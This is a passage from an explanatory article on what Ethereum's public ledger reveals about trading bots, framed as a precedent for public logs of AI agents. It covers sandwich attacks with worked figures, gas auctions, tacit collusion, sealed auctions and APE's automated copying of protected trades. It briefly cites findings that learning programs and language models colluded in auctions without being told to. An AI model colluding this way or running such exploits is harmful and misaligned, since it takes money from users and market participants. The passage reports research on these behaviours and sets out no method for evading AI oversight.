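# Public blockchain records of trading bots as a precedent for AI agent logs

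## What a public blockchain records about a trading bot

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers store, check and extend together, and that anyone can read. Ethereum, a public blockchain launched in 2015, also runs programs, many of which people use to trade digital tokens. Automated traders, or bots, soon began using them too. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), an early study of these bots, found a period after late 2017 when they often made more than 1,000 arbitrage trades a day. The ledger permanently records every trade that executes, and outsiders can read many trades seconds before they take effect.

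*SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a warning posted on Reddit in August 2014, before the Ethereum network opened. A pseudonymous algorithmic trader called pmcgoohan wrote that the parties who assemble Ethereum's blocks could read a pending trade and place their own trades before and after it. Rival traders, victims, researchers and prosecutors have since all used the blockchain's public record. It is less clear whether this visibility restrained the trading bots or mainly served people who analysed and copied their trades. The answer matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, because some proposals would log their actions where outsiders can read them.

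### From signature to permanent record

Suppose a bot finds the same token at different prices on two exchanges and tries to profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one, which is called arbitrage. The bot needs an account, which the network identifies by an address, a string of characters that need not reveal who controls the account. The bot then writes a transaction, a signed instruction to the network. *Transactions*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, lists the contents: the sender's address, the recipient's address, an amount of ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), a data field, limits on the fee, and a nonce, which is a counter that numbers the account's transactions. The signature, made with the sender's private key, proves that whoever holds the key approved the instruction. Software can hold the key, although the documentation describes such accounts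 as managed by a human, and a transaction has no field that records whether a human or software signed it.

A bot usually sends its transactions to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs when someone sends it a transaction. An arbitrage bot can use its own contract to trade on both exchanges in turn. Daian and colleagues explain that this contract can undo the whole batch of trades if any one fails, so the operator never completes the purchase without the sale. Programmers call such an all-or-nothing transaction atomic.

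Running the contract consumes gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, and the gas price is the fee that the sender offers per unit. Under the rules in *Gas and fees*, another page of the documentation, the total comes to

fee = gas used × (base fee + priority fee).

The protocol sets the base fee and destroys it, while the priority fee, or tip, goes to the block's proposer. A plain transfer of ETH uses 21,000 units of gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei per unit, it costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH). A larger tip can get a transaction an earlier place in the block, and bots have competed for the same trade by publicly outbidding one another.

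The bot sends the signed transaction to one of the network's computers, called nodes, and the nodes pass it to each other until it has spread across the network. It then waits in the mempool, the pool of transactions that have been broadcast but not yet included in a block. Anyone who runs a node can read it there and simulate it against the current state of the ledger to see what it would earn. Operators with well-connected nodes see it first.

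According to *Blocks*, the protocol randomly picks a validator every twelve seconds to propose the next block, a batch of transactions in a fixed order. Validators qualify by depositing 32 ETH as collateral. Until 2022, miners competed for this role by computation. Many validators now rely on specialists called builders, who fill blocks with transactions and bid for a validator to propose them. The validator first sees only the bid and a header containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the block's contents, and it signs before the builder reveals the transactions. Builders also take transactions directly from traders, so a bot can bypass the public mempool.

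This hand-off happens outside the Ethereum protocol, through intermediaries called relays that both sides have to trust. *Glamsterdam*, the documentation's page on the next major upgrade, describes a plan to build the exchange into the protocol. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), by late November developers had set a date for another test deployment but not for the live network.

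After the block is published, other validators check the result by executing its transactions again in the same order. Each block contains a fingerprint, or hash, of the previous one, so altering an old transaction would change every later hash, and everyone running a node would notice. The block eventually becomes final, and *Transactions* estimates that an attack that could still change it would cost many billions of dollars.

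### The price of a place in the queue

Transactions in a block execute one at a time, each from the state that the one before it left. Whoever fixes the order therefore decides which of two bots gets the cheap token and which pays for a failed attempt. The profit available from including, excluding or reordering transactions is maximal extractable value, or MEV. The "M" first stood for "miner", in the term that Daian and colleagues introduced. Mancino and Sevim write it as a maximum. If s₀ is the state of the ledger and A the set of pending actions, then

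MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A),

where Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A. This is a ceiling on what a perfectly informed party could take. Competition, delays and failed attempts keep the sum that traders collect below it.

Searchers, the operators of bots that look for profitable transactions, collect a large part of this value. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, in Ethereum's documentation, describes their common trades. In one arbitrage, a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH by exploiting a price difference between two exchanges, Uniswap and Sushiswap. Searchers also profit from liquidations. A lending contract holds a borrower's collateral and lets anyone trigger its sale to repay the lenders if it loses too much value against the loan. The borrower pays a penalty, part of which goes to whoever triggered the sale first. Arbitrage brings prices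 on different exchanges together, and quick liquidation protects lenders. It is harder to see a benefit in the sandwich attack, in which a bot trades just before and just after a victim to profit from the price movement that the victim's trade causes.

The attack depends on how automated exchanges set prices. Such an exchange is a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades with anyone who calls it. In the constant-product design the reserves x and y must satisfy

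x · y = k

after every trade, and k stays the same if the exchange charges no fee. A buyer who pays in an amount Δy of one token receives

Δx = x − k / (y + Δy)

of the other. Each purchase makes the token scarcer in the reserve and raises the price for the next buyer.

A pool might hold 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. Their product, k, is 2 billion, and the starting price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. A user who spends 20,000 USDC brings the pool to 2,020,000 USDC, so it must then hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,020,000 = 990.10 ETH. The user receives the difference, about 9.90 ETH.

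Suppose a bot reads that order in the mempool and pays to have one of its own transactions placed just before it and another just after. The bot buys ETH with 40,000 USDC in the first transaction and sells it in the second, after the victim's purchase.

| Step | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 | |
| Bot buys with 40,000 USDC | 980.39 | 2,040,000 | 19.61 ETH |
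| Victim buys with 20,000 USDC | 970.87 | 2,060,000 | 9.52 ETH |
| Bot sells its 19.61 ETH | 990.48 | 2,019,220 | 40,780 USDC |

The bot makes about 780 USDC before paying gas for its two transactions. This profit comes from the victim, who gets 9.52 ETH, about 0.38 ETH less than without the bot. That 0.38 ETH stays in the pool, which ends with 780 USDC less than it would have held after the victim's trade alone. An exchange fee of 0.3 per cent on each of the bot's trades would cut the profit further, by roughly 240 USDC.

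Traders can limit their losses by setting a minimum amount to receive from a swap. *Transactions* gives the example of swapping 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH, a token form of ETH. If the pool cannot deliver the minimum, the swap fails. The attack in the table works only if the victim will accept about 3.9 per cent less than the swap would have returned without the attack. If the victim will accept only 1 per cent less, the bot can spend only about 10,100 USDC on its trade ahead of the victim's, for a profit of about 200 USDC.

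The sandwich bot also runs a risk that an arbitrage bot can avoid by fitting its whole trade into one atomic transaction. A sandwich takes two transactions with a stranger's in between, so if the bot's sale doesn't go through as planned, it is left with 19.61 ETH that it bought at a raised price.

### Visibility before and after execution

The bot in this example had visibility before execution, because it saw the victim's order while there was still time to trade ahead of it. The victim could find the bot's two trades, one on either side of the purchase, only through visibility after execution, when they were already in the finished block and could not be prevented.

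A transaction can appear in the public mempool without being recorded on the chain, or the reverse. One sent directly to a block builder skips the public mempool, but once it is on the chain, it is as readable as any other transaction. If a sender broadcasts a transaction and then replaces it with a new version, the old version is briefly visible to everyone but is not recorded on the chain.

The boundary is slightly imprecise, because a block takes time to become final and someone with enough power over block production could rewrite a recent one. Daian and colleagues coined the term "time-bandit attack" for rewriting past blocks to seize the value in them. For ordinary traders and their victims, inclusion in a block is the practical cut-off.

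In *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the security literature, Hu and Ruan (2026) similarly judge defences by timing. They separate preventive monitors from forensic tools by whether detection and response come before the loss is irreversible. In principle, someone could restrain a bot before a harmful trade executes, by blocking the trade or getting another transaction in ahead of it. Afterwards, the only options are to recover the loss or penalise the operator. But early visibility can also enable harm, since the bot in the example could not have found its victim without it.

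### What the chain holds and what it lacks

A public blockchain records only the bot actions that reach the chain, but it records those in detail. Daian and colleagues reconstructed a trade from November 2018 in which someone had offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. A bot bought the token and sold it to that buyer in a single transaction. The chain shows the bot's address, the exchange, the 0.14 ETH spent and the 0.93 ETH received, the 113,265 units of gas used at 134.02 gwei each, and the block that included the transaction. After the fee, the bot had made about 0.77 ETH.

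The same block holds a failed transaction from a rival bot, which arrived second, gained nothing and still paid for 33,547 units of gas. When a transaction fails inside a block, it stays there and its sender still pays the fee, so the chain records many unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. But if a sender sets the gas limit too low for even a plain transfer, nodes reject the transaction before it enters a block, so the sender pays nothing and the chain has no record of the attempt.

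Contracts are public too, but few people can read them in the form the chain stores. The transaction that deploys a contract includes its bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's nodes execute. The programmer's source code is available only if someone uploads it to a site such as Etherscan, which displays the contents of the chain. Without the source code, a reader may not even know which function a transaction called, because the data field identifies the function by four bytes, which several known functions can share. Some payments are also hard to follow. Token transfers normally leave a standard log entry, but a plain transfer of ETH between two contracts does not, so analysts need special tracing tools to follow it. *Glamsterdam* lists a change that would add a log entry for these ETH transfers.

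Many of the bids that bots make against each other never reach the chain. In the Free Coin case, the two bots broadcast 85 transactions within fourteen seconds, each repeatedly replacing its own last bid. Ethereum admits only one transaction for each combination of account and nonce, so only two of the 85 entered the block. The researchers know about the other 83 because they ran modified nodes that saved transactions the network normally discards.

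A larger gap is trades on centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' assets and match orders on their own systems. When an arbitrage bot buys ETH from an on-chain pool and sells it on such an exchange, the chain records only the purchase. Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate that traders took $233.8 million from this kind of arbitrage in the 19 months to March 2025, and they treat the published totals as lower bounds because many strategies escape detection.

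The chain does not record the operator's name, but it does link all the trades made from the same address, which let Daian and colleagues rank the top ten bots by profit. One operator may control several addresses, and the researchers did not try to group addresses by operator.

The same authors remark that a bot's intent is "often explicit" in its orders. That is a fair description of a purchase and resale inside one transaction, where the trades make the purpose plain, but an investigator may need to know things the chain does not record. The search for opportunities runs on the operator's own machines, and the chain has no trace of the trades the bot evaluated but did not make, or of the operator's instructions. It also does not show whether the operator meant to target a particular user or had never thought about who would lose.

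### From exposure to discipline

The claim that the record disciplined the bots is about conduct, so it needs an observable test. It would be true if bots committed fewer harmful acts, or if each act did less harm. It would also be true if someone imposed sanctions and the bots' operators, or others like them, behaved differently afterwards.

The harm from a sandwich attack is the difference between what the victim received and what they would have received without the attack, which is 0.38 ETH in the worked example. The bot's profit is a poor measure of this harm. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* reports that in highly contested arbitrage, searchers may have to pay 90 per cent or more of their revenue to the validator in fees. If competition forced the sandwich bot to pay 90 per cent, it would keep only 78 of its 780 USDC, but the victim's loss would be the same.

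The number of bots is also a misleading measure of discipline, because some bots do useful work and a searcher who leaves Ethereum may move to another blockchain with less competition, as some did to Binance Smart Chain. Even a real fall in sandwich attacks might have nothing to do with people reading the record. Users may have set tighter minimums on what they would accept from a trade, or sent their orders where bots could not see them. An argument that the record disciplined bot operators therefore has to connect the change in their conduct to something a person or institution did with the exposed information.

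That connection requires someone to detect the harmful act among ordinary trades and attribute it to at least an address, and to a person or company if the response is a lawsuit or prosecution. Then a party must be able and willing to respond. Hu and Ruan similarly define accountability as the condition that misbehaviour can be "attributed and penalized", and call it weaker than prevention. They add that accountability becomes fragile when an adversary can censor or delay the evidence, or when submitting it costs too much.

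Ethereum can penalize its own validators for what they sign without learning their names. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same slot, the signatures prove the offence and link it to a key with a 32 ETH deposit, and the protocol destroys some or all of that deposit. Ethereum can't penalize a sandwich attack this way because the attack breaks no protocol rule, the bot's address has no deposit to forfeit, and the operator can always open another address.

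Some people who lost money to early bots could see on the blockchain which address had taken it, but did not know who was behind that address. Daian and colleagues describe users who lost ETH when a bot exploited their typing errors. They left messages for its operator on the public comment pages of sites that display the chain. One asked, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?" Another wrote of needing the money to stay in education. The researchers could not verify the stories. Nothing in the protocol obliged the operator to reply or return the money.

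## How bots bid when rivals can see their bids

On Ethereum in 2018, two bots that found the same profitable trade often competed for it by publicly raising their gas prices. Daian and colleagues named this contest a priority gas auction, or PGA. Each bot broadcast a transaction that made the trade and watched the mempool for its rival's. To raise its bid, a bot sent the transaction again with the same nonce and a higher gas price. Miners preferred the version that appeared to pay more, so the new bid replaced the old one. The bots could keep raising their bids until the next block ended the auction.

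The losing bot usually pays for its failed transaction too, but it pays only part of what it bid because a failed trade stops early and uses less gas than a successful one.

### The auction for the Free Coin trade

In one such auction, in November 2018, two bots competed for the Free Coin trade, which brought in about 0.79 ETH before fees. The eventual winner bid first, and its rival joined 1.6 seconds later.

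| | Winning bot | Losing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Bids sent | 42 | 43 |
| First bid (gwei per unit of gas) | 25.10 | 25.00 |
| Bid that entered the block | 134.02 | 133.76 |
| Last bid | 7,716.48 | 8,856.24 |
| Gas used | 113,265 | 33,547 |
| Fee paid | 0.0152 ETH | 0.0045 ETH |

The winner spent about 2 per cent of its revenue on the fee. The loser paid a little under a third of that amount and got nothing.

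Arithmetic on the bids that Daian and colleagues list suggests that the losing bot raised its bid by a fixed percentage each time and the winning bot bid slightly more than the loser. The loser's bids fit an opening bid of 25 gwei and raises of exactly 15 per cent. For example, 25 × 1.15¹² is 133.76, and 25 × 1.15⁴², after the 42 raises in a run of 43 bids, is 8,856.24. Each of the winner's listed bids after its first is 0.2 per cent above one of the loser's, such as 28.81 gwei against 28.75 and 7,716.48 against 7,701.08.

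The researchers' nodes received the winning bid 0.65 seconds before the bid it narrowly beat. The winner may have had a better connection to its rival than the researchers had, or its operator may have worked out the 15 per cent schedule and programmed the bot to anticipate the next step. Both explanations require the rival's bids to be public.

The bots could not see when the auction was over. The mining pool that found the block had probably fixed its list of transactions about five seconds in, when the highest bid was 134.02 gwei. The bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds. At the last bid of 8,856.24 gwei, a trade that used as much gas as the winner's would have cost about 1.00 ETH in fees, more than the trade brought in.

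Bidding 8,856.24 gwei could have reduced the losing bot's loss. Its previous offer was 7,701.08 gwei, and a failed transaction at that price would have cost it about 0.26 ETH, while winning at the higher price would have cost it about 0.21 ETH. When losers also pay, a bidder can do better by offering more than the prize is worth than by giving up. Game theorists call this kind of contest a dollar auction, after a game in which people bid for a dollar bill and the losers pay too.

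### A model of the auction

Daian and colleagues model a PGA as a game between two players, since two bots fought most of the auctions they observed. The prize is worth 1. Players can bid at any moment, but each sees the other's bids only after a delay, Δ, which is shorter for a player with better network connections. The network limits how fast anyone can send replacements, so a player must wait a short interval, δ, between its own bids. The opening bid, s, must be high enough for a miner to include the transaction even if nobody else bids.

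Each time a bot raises its bid, it must do so by at least a minimum fraction, ι. Parity, then the most common Ethereum node software according to the authors, set ι at 12.5 per cent by default and did not pass on smaller raises. This minimum applies only to the bot's own previous bid, so a bot that raises its bid enough can still beat its rival by a tiny margin, as the winner of the Free Coin trade did.

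The length of the auction is random because miners find blocks at random times. The probability that no block has arrived after t seconds is

e^(−λt),

where 1/λ, the average wait, was about 15 seconds. If the block arrives while a player leads with a bid of b, that player earns 1 − b. The other pays ℓ(b′), some fraction of its own last bid b′.

The random ending gives bots a reason to bid repeatedly. If everyone knew exactly when the next block would come, each bot could wait until it was too late for rivals to respond and then send a single bid. The contest would in effect be a sealed-bid auction.

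The bid that rivals see is a price per unit of gas, not the total cost. Miners' software treats a replacement transaction as if it used as much gas as the one it replaces, and bots exploited this. Some of the same researchers had released GasToken, a token that let a bot store gas when it was cheap and claim a refund during an auction. A bot with the token could bid a higher gas price for the same total cost, and the authors write that bots soon needed it to compete.

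### Blind raises and counterbids

In the simplest strategy that Daian and colleagues observed, which they call blind raising, a bot ignores its rival and follows a schedule:

bid number k = b₀ × (1 + f)ᵏ, sent at time kδ.

Here b₀ is the opening bid and f is the fractional raise, often 12.5, 21 or 70 per cent. The losing bot's bids in the Free Coin auction fit this formula with f at 15 per cent, although they were not evenly spaced in time.

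A bot saves time by raising its bids blindly, without waiting to see its rival's. A bot that reacts must wait for the rival's bid to reach it. If that delay is longer than the interval between the blind raiser's bids, the blind raiser has already moved to a higher price by the time the other bot responds. Under this condition, some blind schedule provably has an advantage over any deterministic reactive strategy.

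In reactive counterbidding, a bot watches its rival's bids. It opens at the minimum and waits until the rival takes the lead, then immediately bids just enough to satisfy the minimum raise and get back in front. It stops at 1 + ℓ(b), where b is its own last bid, because beyond that point winning would cost more than losing.

A well-connected counterbidder leaves its rival in front only for the short interval δ before it can bid again. Let r be the profit that the blind raiser would make if nobody opposed it, and c the cost of losing, which the authors treat as fixed for this calculation. Counterbidding pays if

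e^(−λδ) × r − (1 − e^(−λδ)) × c > 0.

Researchers measured an average gap of 0.4 seconds between bids. If the gap is 0.4 seconds and a block takes 15 seconds on average, the probability that a block arrives during the gap is only 2.6 per cent, so the counterbidder is nearly always ahead when the auction ends. Operators had good reason to pay for faster connections, and the researchers found that the bots' delays fell substantially over time.

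### Cooperation and punishment

Every raise in a contest like this transfers some of the prize from the bots to the miner, so the two bots would earn more in total if they bid slowly and in small steps. Daian and colleagues describe a strategy that could sustain this without a private agreement between the operators. The bots take turns at set times, and each raises by the smallest amount the network allows. If one bids early or too high, the other immediately bids 1 + ℓ(b), where b is the offending bid, which leaves no profit for either bot. Game theorists call this a grim trigger because a single defection permanently ends the cooperation.

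A bot that jumps the queue gains only if the block arrives before its rival can respond. Suppose it bids b, and let p be the probability that a block arrives within the response delay. Its expected payoff is then

p × (1 − b) − (1 − p) × c.

At the authors' estimated delay of 0.1 seconds, p is about 0.7 per cent, so a defector has a tiny chance of an early win and will very probably face a punishing bid. The authors use these measurements to show that waiting one's turn always has the higher expected payoff if the other bot follows the strategy. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither bot can do better by changing its strategy alone.

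The equilibrium fails if bots respond slowly. In one of the paper's examples, turns last two seconds and a rival needs three to respond, so defecting becomes profitable at some point in the auction. The other bot can foresee this and has a reason to defect one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the start of the auction.

Grim trigger also works only if the threat is believable. A punisher that bids 1 + ℓ(b) and wins ends up with −ℓ(b), which is no worse than losing after a bid of b. But both bots can expect to lose money from then on, and the proof assumes that the punisher carries out the threat anyway.

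All of this depends on bots seeing each other's bids before execution. If bids were sealed, a bot could learn of a defection only from the finished block, too late to respond. Suppose two bots compete in a sealed auction for a prize of 1 ETH, with bids in steps of 0.01 ETH and no charge for losing. If one bids 0.50 ETH, the other can win by bidding 0.51. This incentive to outbid can push both bids to 0.99, where neither bot can gain by going higher. Each then has an even chance of earning 0.01 ETH, for an expected profit of 0.005 ETH, and the miner receives almost the entire prize.

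Human bidders have used public bids in a similar way. The US Federal Communications Commission sells radio spectrum in auctions with many rounds, and at first it published every bid and the bidder's identity after each round. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that this openness made the auctions more efficient but also gave bidders ways to collude tacitly. The commission later made bidders choose their offers from a menu and let each withdraw bids in at most two rounds, which limited the ways they could retaliate against each other.

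Bidders can still cooperate when bids are sealed if they meet repeatedly and learn something after each round. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes repeated auctions with two bidders who value the prize equally. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both to bid the full value. The paper cites Banchio and Skrzypacz, who found that simple learning programs came to collude in this setting without being told to. In the paper's own version of the auction, bidders find out after each round whether they won and what the lowest winning bid would have been. Repeated sealed auctions can allow bidders to punish a defector in the next auction, while visible bids allow them to do so within the same one.

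### Evidence that bots cooperated

Daian and colleagues compared the model with bids saved by six modified nodes, which they ran in data centres in different places with synchronised clocks. Each node was connected to about 256 others. Over nine months the six collected 708,385,840 observations of suspected arbitrage bots. A single bid usually produced hundreds of observations, because the researchers logged one every time a neighbouring node passed on a transaction.

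Even this data had gaps. Storing every transaction was impractical, so the researchers followed only accounts they had seen making arbitrage trades or unusually high replacement bids, and their record of an auction could omit other bots that took part. They grouped bids into auctions by time, which may sometimes have combined unrelated auctions. They also excluded bots with fewer than four bids in an auction, and some of the nodes were offline for part of the period.

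The main evidence for cooperation is the size of the raises. Early in the period, bots raised their bids by widely varying amounts. Later, almost all of the median raises were 12.5 or 15 per cent. The lower figure is both the minimum raise in Parity and the one the cooperative strategy recommends. The authors interpret this change as a move towards cooperation that could have developed without any contact between operators. They do not claim that cooperation was perfect or that the bots were playing the exact equilibrium in the model. They point out that perfectly cooperating bots would have had no need to bid against each other in public.

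The bots' profits fit this account but do not prove it. In 138,948 trades that brought in revenue in every asset traded, the winner kept a median of 65 per cent of the revenue after paying its gas fee. Most of these trades had only one bidder, so the figure is weak evidence of how bots treated their rivals. In the contested auctions, profits clustered around zero, though on average the winners still kept most of the revenue. The profit estimates leave out the cost of servers and the fees for failed attempts.

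The software offers a simpler explanation for the 12.5 per cent raises. Bots on a network of Parity nodes could not make smaller raises, and a bot trying to win as cheaply as possible has no reason to make larger ones. Reactive counterbidding, which is purely competitive, also uses the minimum raise whenever that is enough to take the lead. Bots that did not update their strategies left the market, so the average raise could have moved towards the minimum even if no surviving bot changed its behaviour.

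The cluster of raises at 15 per cent is harder to explain by a default of 12.5 per cent, but the Free Coin auction suggests how it could arise. The losing bot raised its bid by 15 per cent each time, and the winner, by staying 0.2 per cent above it, also raised its own bids by 15 per cent. In data on the size of raises, the two look like bots that had settled on the same small increase, but they were competing, and they pushed the price above the value of the prize within fourteen seconds.

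The number of bids is also evidence against cooperation. Bots sharing an opportunity would want to raise their bids slowly and rarely. In the early auctions each bot typically made ten raises or fewer, but over time bots made more raises, with shorter delays between them. Smaller raises explain some of this, since a bot needs more of them to reach a given price. Even so, the pattern looks more like competition on speed than an agreement to take turns.

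*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) examines learning programs that bid to supply power and finds that high prices alone cannot show whether they colluded. In one of its test markets, prices were above the competitive level but the programs did not punish a rival that deviated, so the paper attributes the prices to the structure of the market. An equivalent test for Ethereum would check whether a bot that bid early or too high drew a ruinous bid from its rival. Daian and colleagues published data on raises, delays and profits but did not report this test. Their data are consistent with both tacit cooperation and hard competition under a rule that set the minimum raise.

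Operators may also have cooperated without leaving a trace, by privately agreeing to divide the opportunities so that only one bot bid on each. The authors acknowledge that this could explain some of the many trades with a single bidder, although operators would have had to reveal their identities to each other. The authors also looked for signs that bots were colluding with miners and found none, since the bots' transactions were spread evenly across mining pools.

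If visible bids restrained the bots, they reduced only what the bots paid to miners. The person who had mispriced the Free Coin order lost the same amount whichever bot won and whatever fee it paid. Lower bids also made it more profitable to look for such mistakes.

### Sealed auctions on Ethereum and Polygon

In 2019 Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become normal on blockchains that choose validators by their deposits. Such a network produces blocks at predictable times, and it can announce the next block's proposer in advance, so bots can send their bids to that proposer privately. On Ethereum the change began while the network still used mining. Flashbots, a company that ran an auction between bots and miners, took bids outside the public mempool. *Time to Bribe* (Wahrstätter, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest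 bidder wins and pays its own bid, with no charge for failed bids. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) still uses this format as the benchmark for private MEV markets.

Other networks have built sealed auctions into their trading systems. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) describes two, both meant to reduce the congestion that public bidding wars cause. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, sells a time advantage to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Polygon, a separate network with low fees, adopted a system called Atlas that holds a first-price auction for each opportunity, in which the winner pays its own bid.

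Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for MEV-X, a company in this business, studied the Polygon auctions. When a user's pending trade will create an arbitrage opportunity, searchers have around 250 milliseconds to submit a signed bid and the trade they want to make. They do not see the other bids or know how many there are. The winner's transaction goes directly after the user's trade, so it can profit from the resulting price difference but cannot go ahead of the user. Searchers must also put down a deposit, which discourages them from flooding the auction with worthless bids.

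From December 2024 to September 2025, the researchers counted 223,356 opportunities but only 17 searchers, of whom five to eight were active in a typical week. One professional searcher offered a larger share of the profit, on average, from addresses it began using later in the period than from its earlier ones. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger competition was cutting into margins.

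The simple model of sealed bidding predicts that bots will bid close to the full value of an opportunity. Seoev and colleagues cite an analysis of Polygon in which bots may or may not notice a given opportunity, and the equilibrium bid is about 80 per cent of its value. Bots in this model bid less than the full value because each might be the only bidder. They do so even though they cannot see or punish each other during the auction.

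Bots could still learn from sealed auctions, because the winning bid goes on the chain afterwards. Seoev and colleagues trained a program to do this. Before each auction, it used data from a sample of five of the ten most recent auctions, including how much of the profit the winners had given up. When the researchers added the program to past auctions, it captured 48.8 per cent of the profit available to a bidder with perfect information. A version without this history won more auctions but overpaid for them, and captured 44.9 per cent. In a second test, the program replaced the most successful searcher and earned 43 per cent more than that searcher had.

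The gains would probably be smaller in a live market. The tests assume that rivals would have bid as they did, but a successful new bidder would give them a reason to change. In the second test, the researchers also had to estimate the best losing bid, which is never published, and they placed it just below the winner's. The difference between the two versions is better evidence that past bids are useful, because both faced the same recorded rivals. Bots that saw bids only after execution had less to react to than bots in an open auction, but they could still learn from each other.

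### Speculative transactions on rollups

Rollups are networks that process transactions cheaply outside Ethereum and regularly post the results to it. On Optimism and Base, two of the largest, a single operator called the sequencer receives transactions directly from users and orders them, giving priority to higher fees. There is no public mempool, so bots cannot see a user's trade before it executes, and they must set their fees without knowing what their rivals are offering.

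Many bots respond by sending speculative transactions, with no guarantee that there is anything to gain. When such a transaction executes, the bot's contract compares prices on the exchanges and trades if it finds a profitable difference. Otherwise it stops, and the operator loses a small fee.

To measure this activity, *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) counted transactions that run a program but change no balance or stored data apart from the fee. Between September 2023 and July 2025, these made up 2.6 per cent of all transactions on Ethereum, 24 per cent on Optimism and 37 per cent on Base, almost 1.4 billion in total. Some came from ordinary users' failed swaps or phishing campaigns rather than trading bots. Bots that the researchers had identified from successful arbitrages and liquidations sent nearly three quarters of these transactions on Optimism and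 nearly 60 per cent on Base, but only 3 per cent on Ethereum.

| Network | Bots' success rate | Profitable bots, successful trades only | Profitable bots, after fees for attempts without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| Optimism | 4.8% | 60% | 24% |
| Base | 2% | 82% | 28% |

To separate guessing from planning, Pahari and colleagues checked whether the amounts in a successful trade already appeared in the data the bot sent with its transaction. If they did, the bot must have worked out at least part of the trade beforehand. The method can mistake a planner for a guesser if the bot disguises its data. Speculative arbitrage bots together lost about 31 ETH on Optimism and 28 ETH on Base. Bots that combined the two approaches, often by calculating a minimum trade in advance and adjusting it on the chain, made about 505 ETH on Optimism and 2,215 ETH on Base.

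The missing mempool only partly explains the spam on rollups. After an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made rollups much cheaper to use, the share of transactions without effect rose markedly. Rollups also lack an equivalent of Ethereum's private services that test bots' transactions and drop those that would fail. Bids on those services are hidden too, yet Ethereum has far less of this spam. Bots appear to flood a network with guesses when they can't see pending transactions, failure costs almost nothing and nobody filters the attempts.

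Most bids in the old gas auctions never reached the chain, but a rollup records nearly every failed attempt, and anyone who wants the full history has to store those too. A complete archive of Ethereum since 2015 takes up about 3.5 terabytes, while one for Base, which opened in 2023, takes up 9 terabytes.

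## Copying a bot's trade from the public record

A rival who reads a bot's pending transaction can see the gas price, the contract the bot calls, the data it sends and the amounts involved. The rival can then send the same instructions from its own address at a higher gas price and take the profit first, without needing to understand why the trade makes money. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) calls this an imitation attack.

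An imitation attack depends on seeing a trade before it executes. The bots in the Free Coin trade were competing for a single mistaken offer, and once one of them had taken it, a third bot would have gained nothing by repeating the winner's instructions. A reader can still learn the method from a finished trade, and it may work on the next mistake. Rebuilding a strategy from old trades takes more skill than copying a pending trade, but the reader doesn't have to act before the next block, because the record is permanent.

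### Address replacement and access checks

The simplest way to copy a trade is search and replace. The copier takes a pending transaction, replaces every occurrence of the sender's address with its own, and runs the result on its own node to see whether it would make money. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested this on past transactions and found it could have earned $35.37 million over 32 months, or about $1.1 million a month.

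Traders responded by adding access checks to their contracts. Qin and colleagues decompiled one contract that carried out liquidations through a function labelled "printMoney". The function accepts calls from only one address, written into its code, so a transaction that makes the same call from any other address fails.

Simple copying fails when the bot's instructions send the proceeds to a second contract that the trader controls. A copier who changes only the sender's address then pays for the gas, and the profit goes to the original trader.

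Neither obstacle hides the contract's code, which anyone can read from the chain as bytecode. A copier blocked by the check in the trader's contract can deploy a copy of that contract without the check, though few people could do that by hand in the seconds before the next block.

### How APE copies a protected trade

Qin and colleagues built a program called APE that automates this work in six stages.

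1. APE runs the pending transaction on a private copy of the ledger and records which contracts it calls and which way each test in their code turns out.
2. It works out which accounts gain from the trade and whether the copier could take their place. If not, it abandons the attempt.
3. It runs the transaction again from the copier's address and traces the effects of the change, to find the tests that now turn out differently.
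4. It identifies the contracts that the copier has to replace. These include contracts with a failed test, contracts that collect the profit and any others whose code always calls one of them.
5. It writes replacement contracts that follow the original path and pay the copier.
6. It tries the complete attack on the private copy and goes ahead only if the revenue would cover all the fees, including those for deploying the new contracts.

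APE usually had to replace only one contract. The replacements were on average about 60 per cent smaller than the originals, since they needed only the code that the trade had used.

APE can copy a trade without identifying its purpose, so it can copy a liquidation, a purchase of digital collectibles or a theft in the same way. It needs an existing transaction to copy, and it cannot copy every transaction. For example, if a contract requires a new signature made with the caller's own key, APE would have to interpret that requirement to meet it. It also cannot copy a strategy that spans several independent transactions, such as an ordinary sandwich attack.

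To test APE's speed, the researchers connected it to two live networks, Ethereum for 26 days and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) for 14 days. They did not send any of the attacks it prepared. APE took an average of 0.07 seconds to produce a copy, while blocks arrived about every 13.3 seconds on Ethereum and every 3 seconds on BSC. On both networks, it finished more than 99 per cent of its copies before the next block reached the researchers' node.

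### A simulated year of copying

Qin and colleagues estimated the possible profit from copying trades by replaying every transaction from August 2021 to July 2022, about 431 million on Ethereum and 2.4 billion on BSC. They first tried simply replacing addresses, and counted a transaction under APE only if the copier had to replace a contract.

| Network | Method | Transactions copied | Simulated profit | Average profit |
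|---|---|---|---|---|
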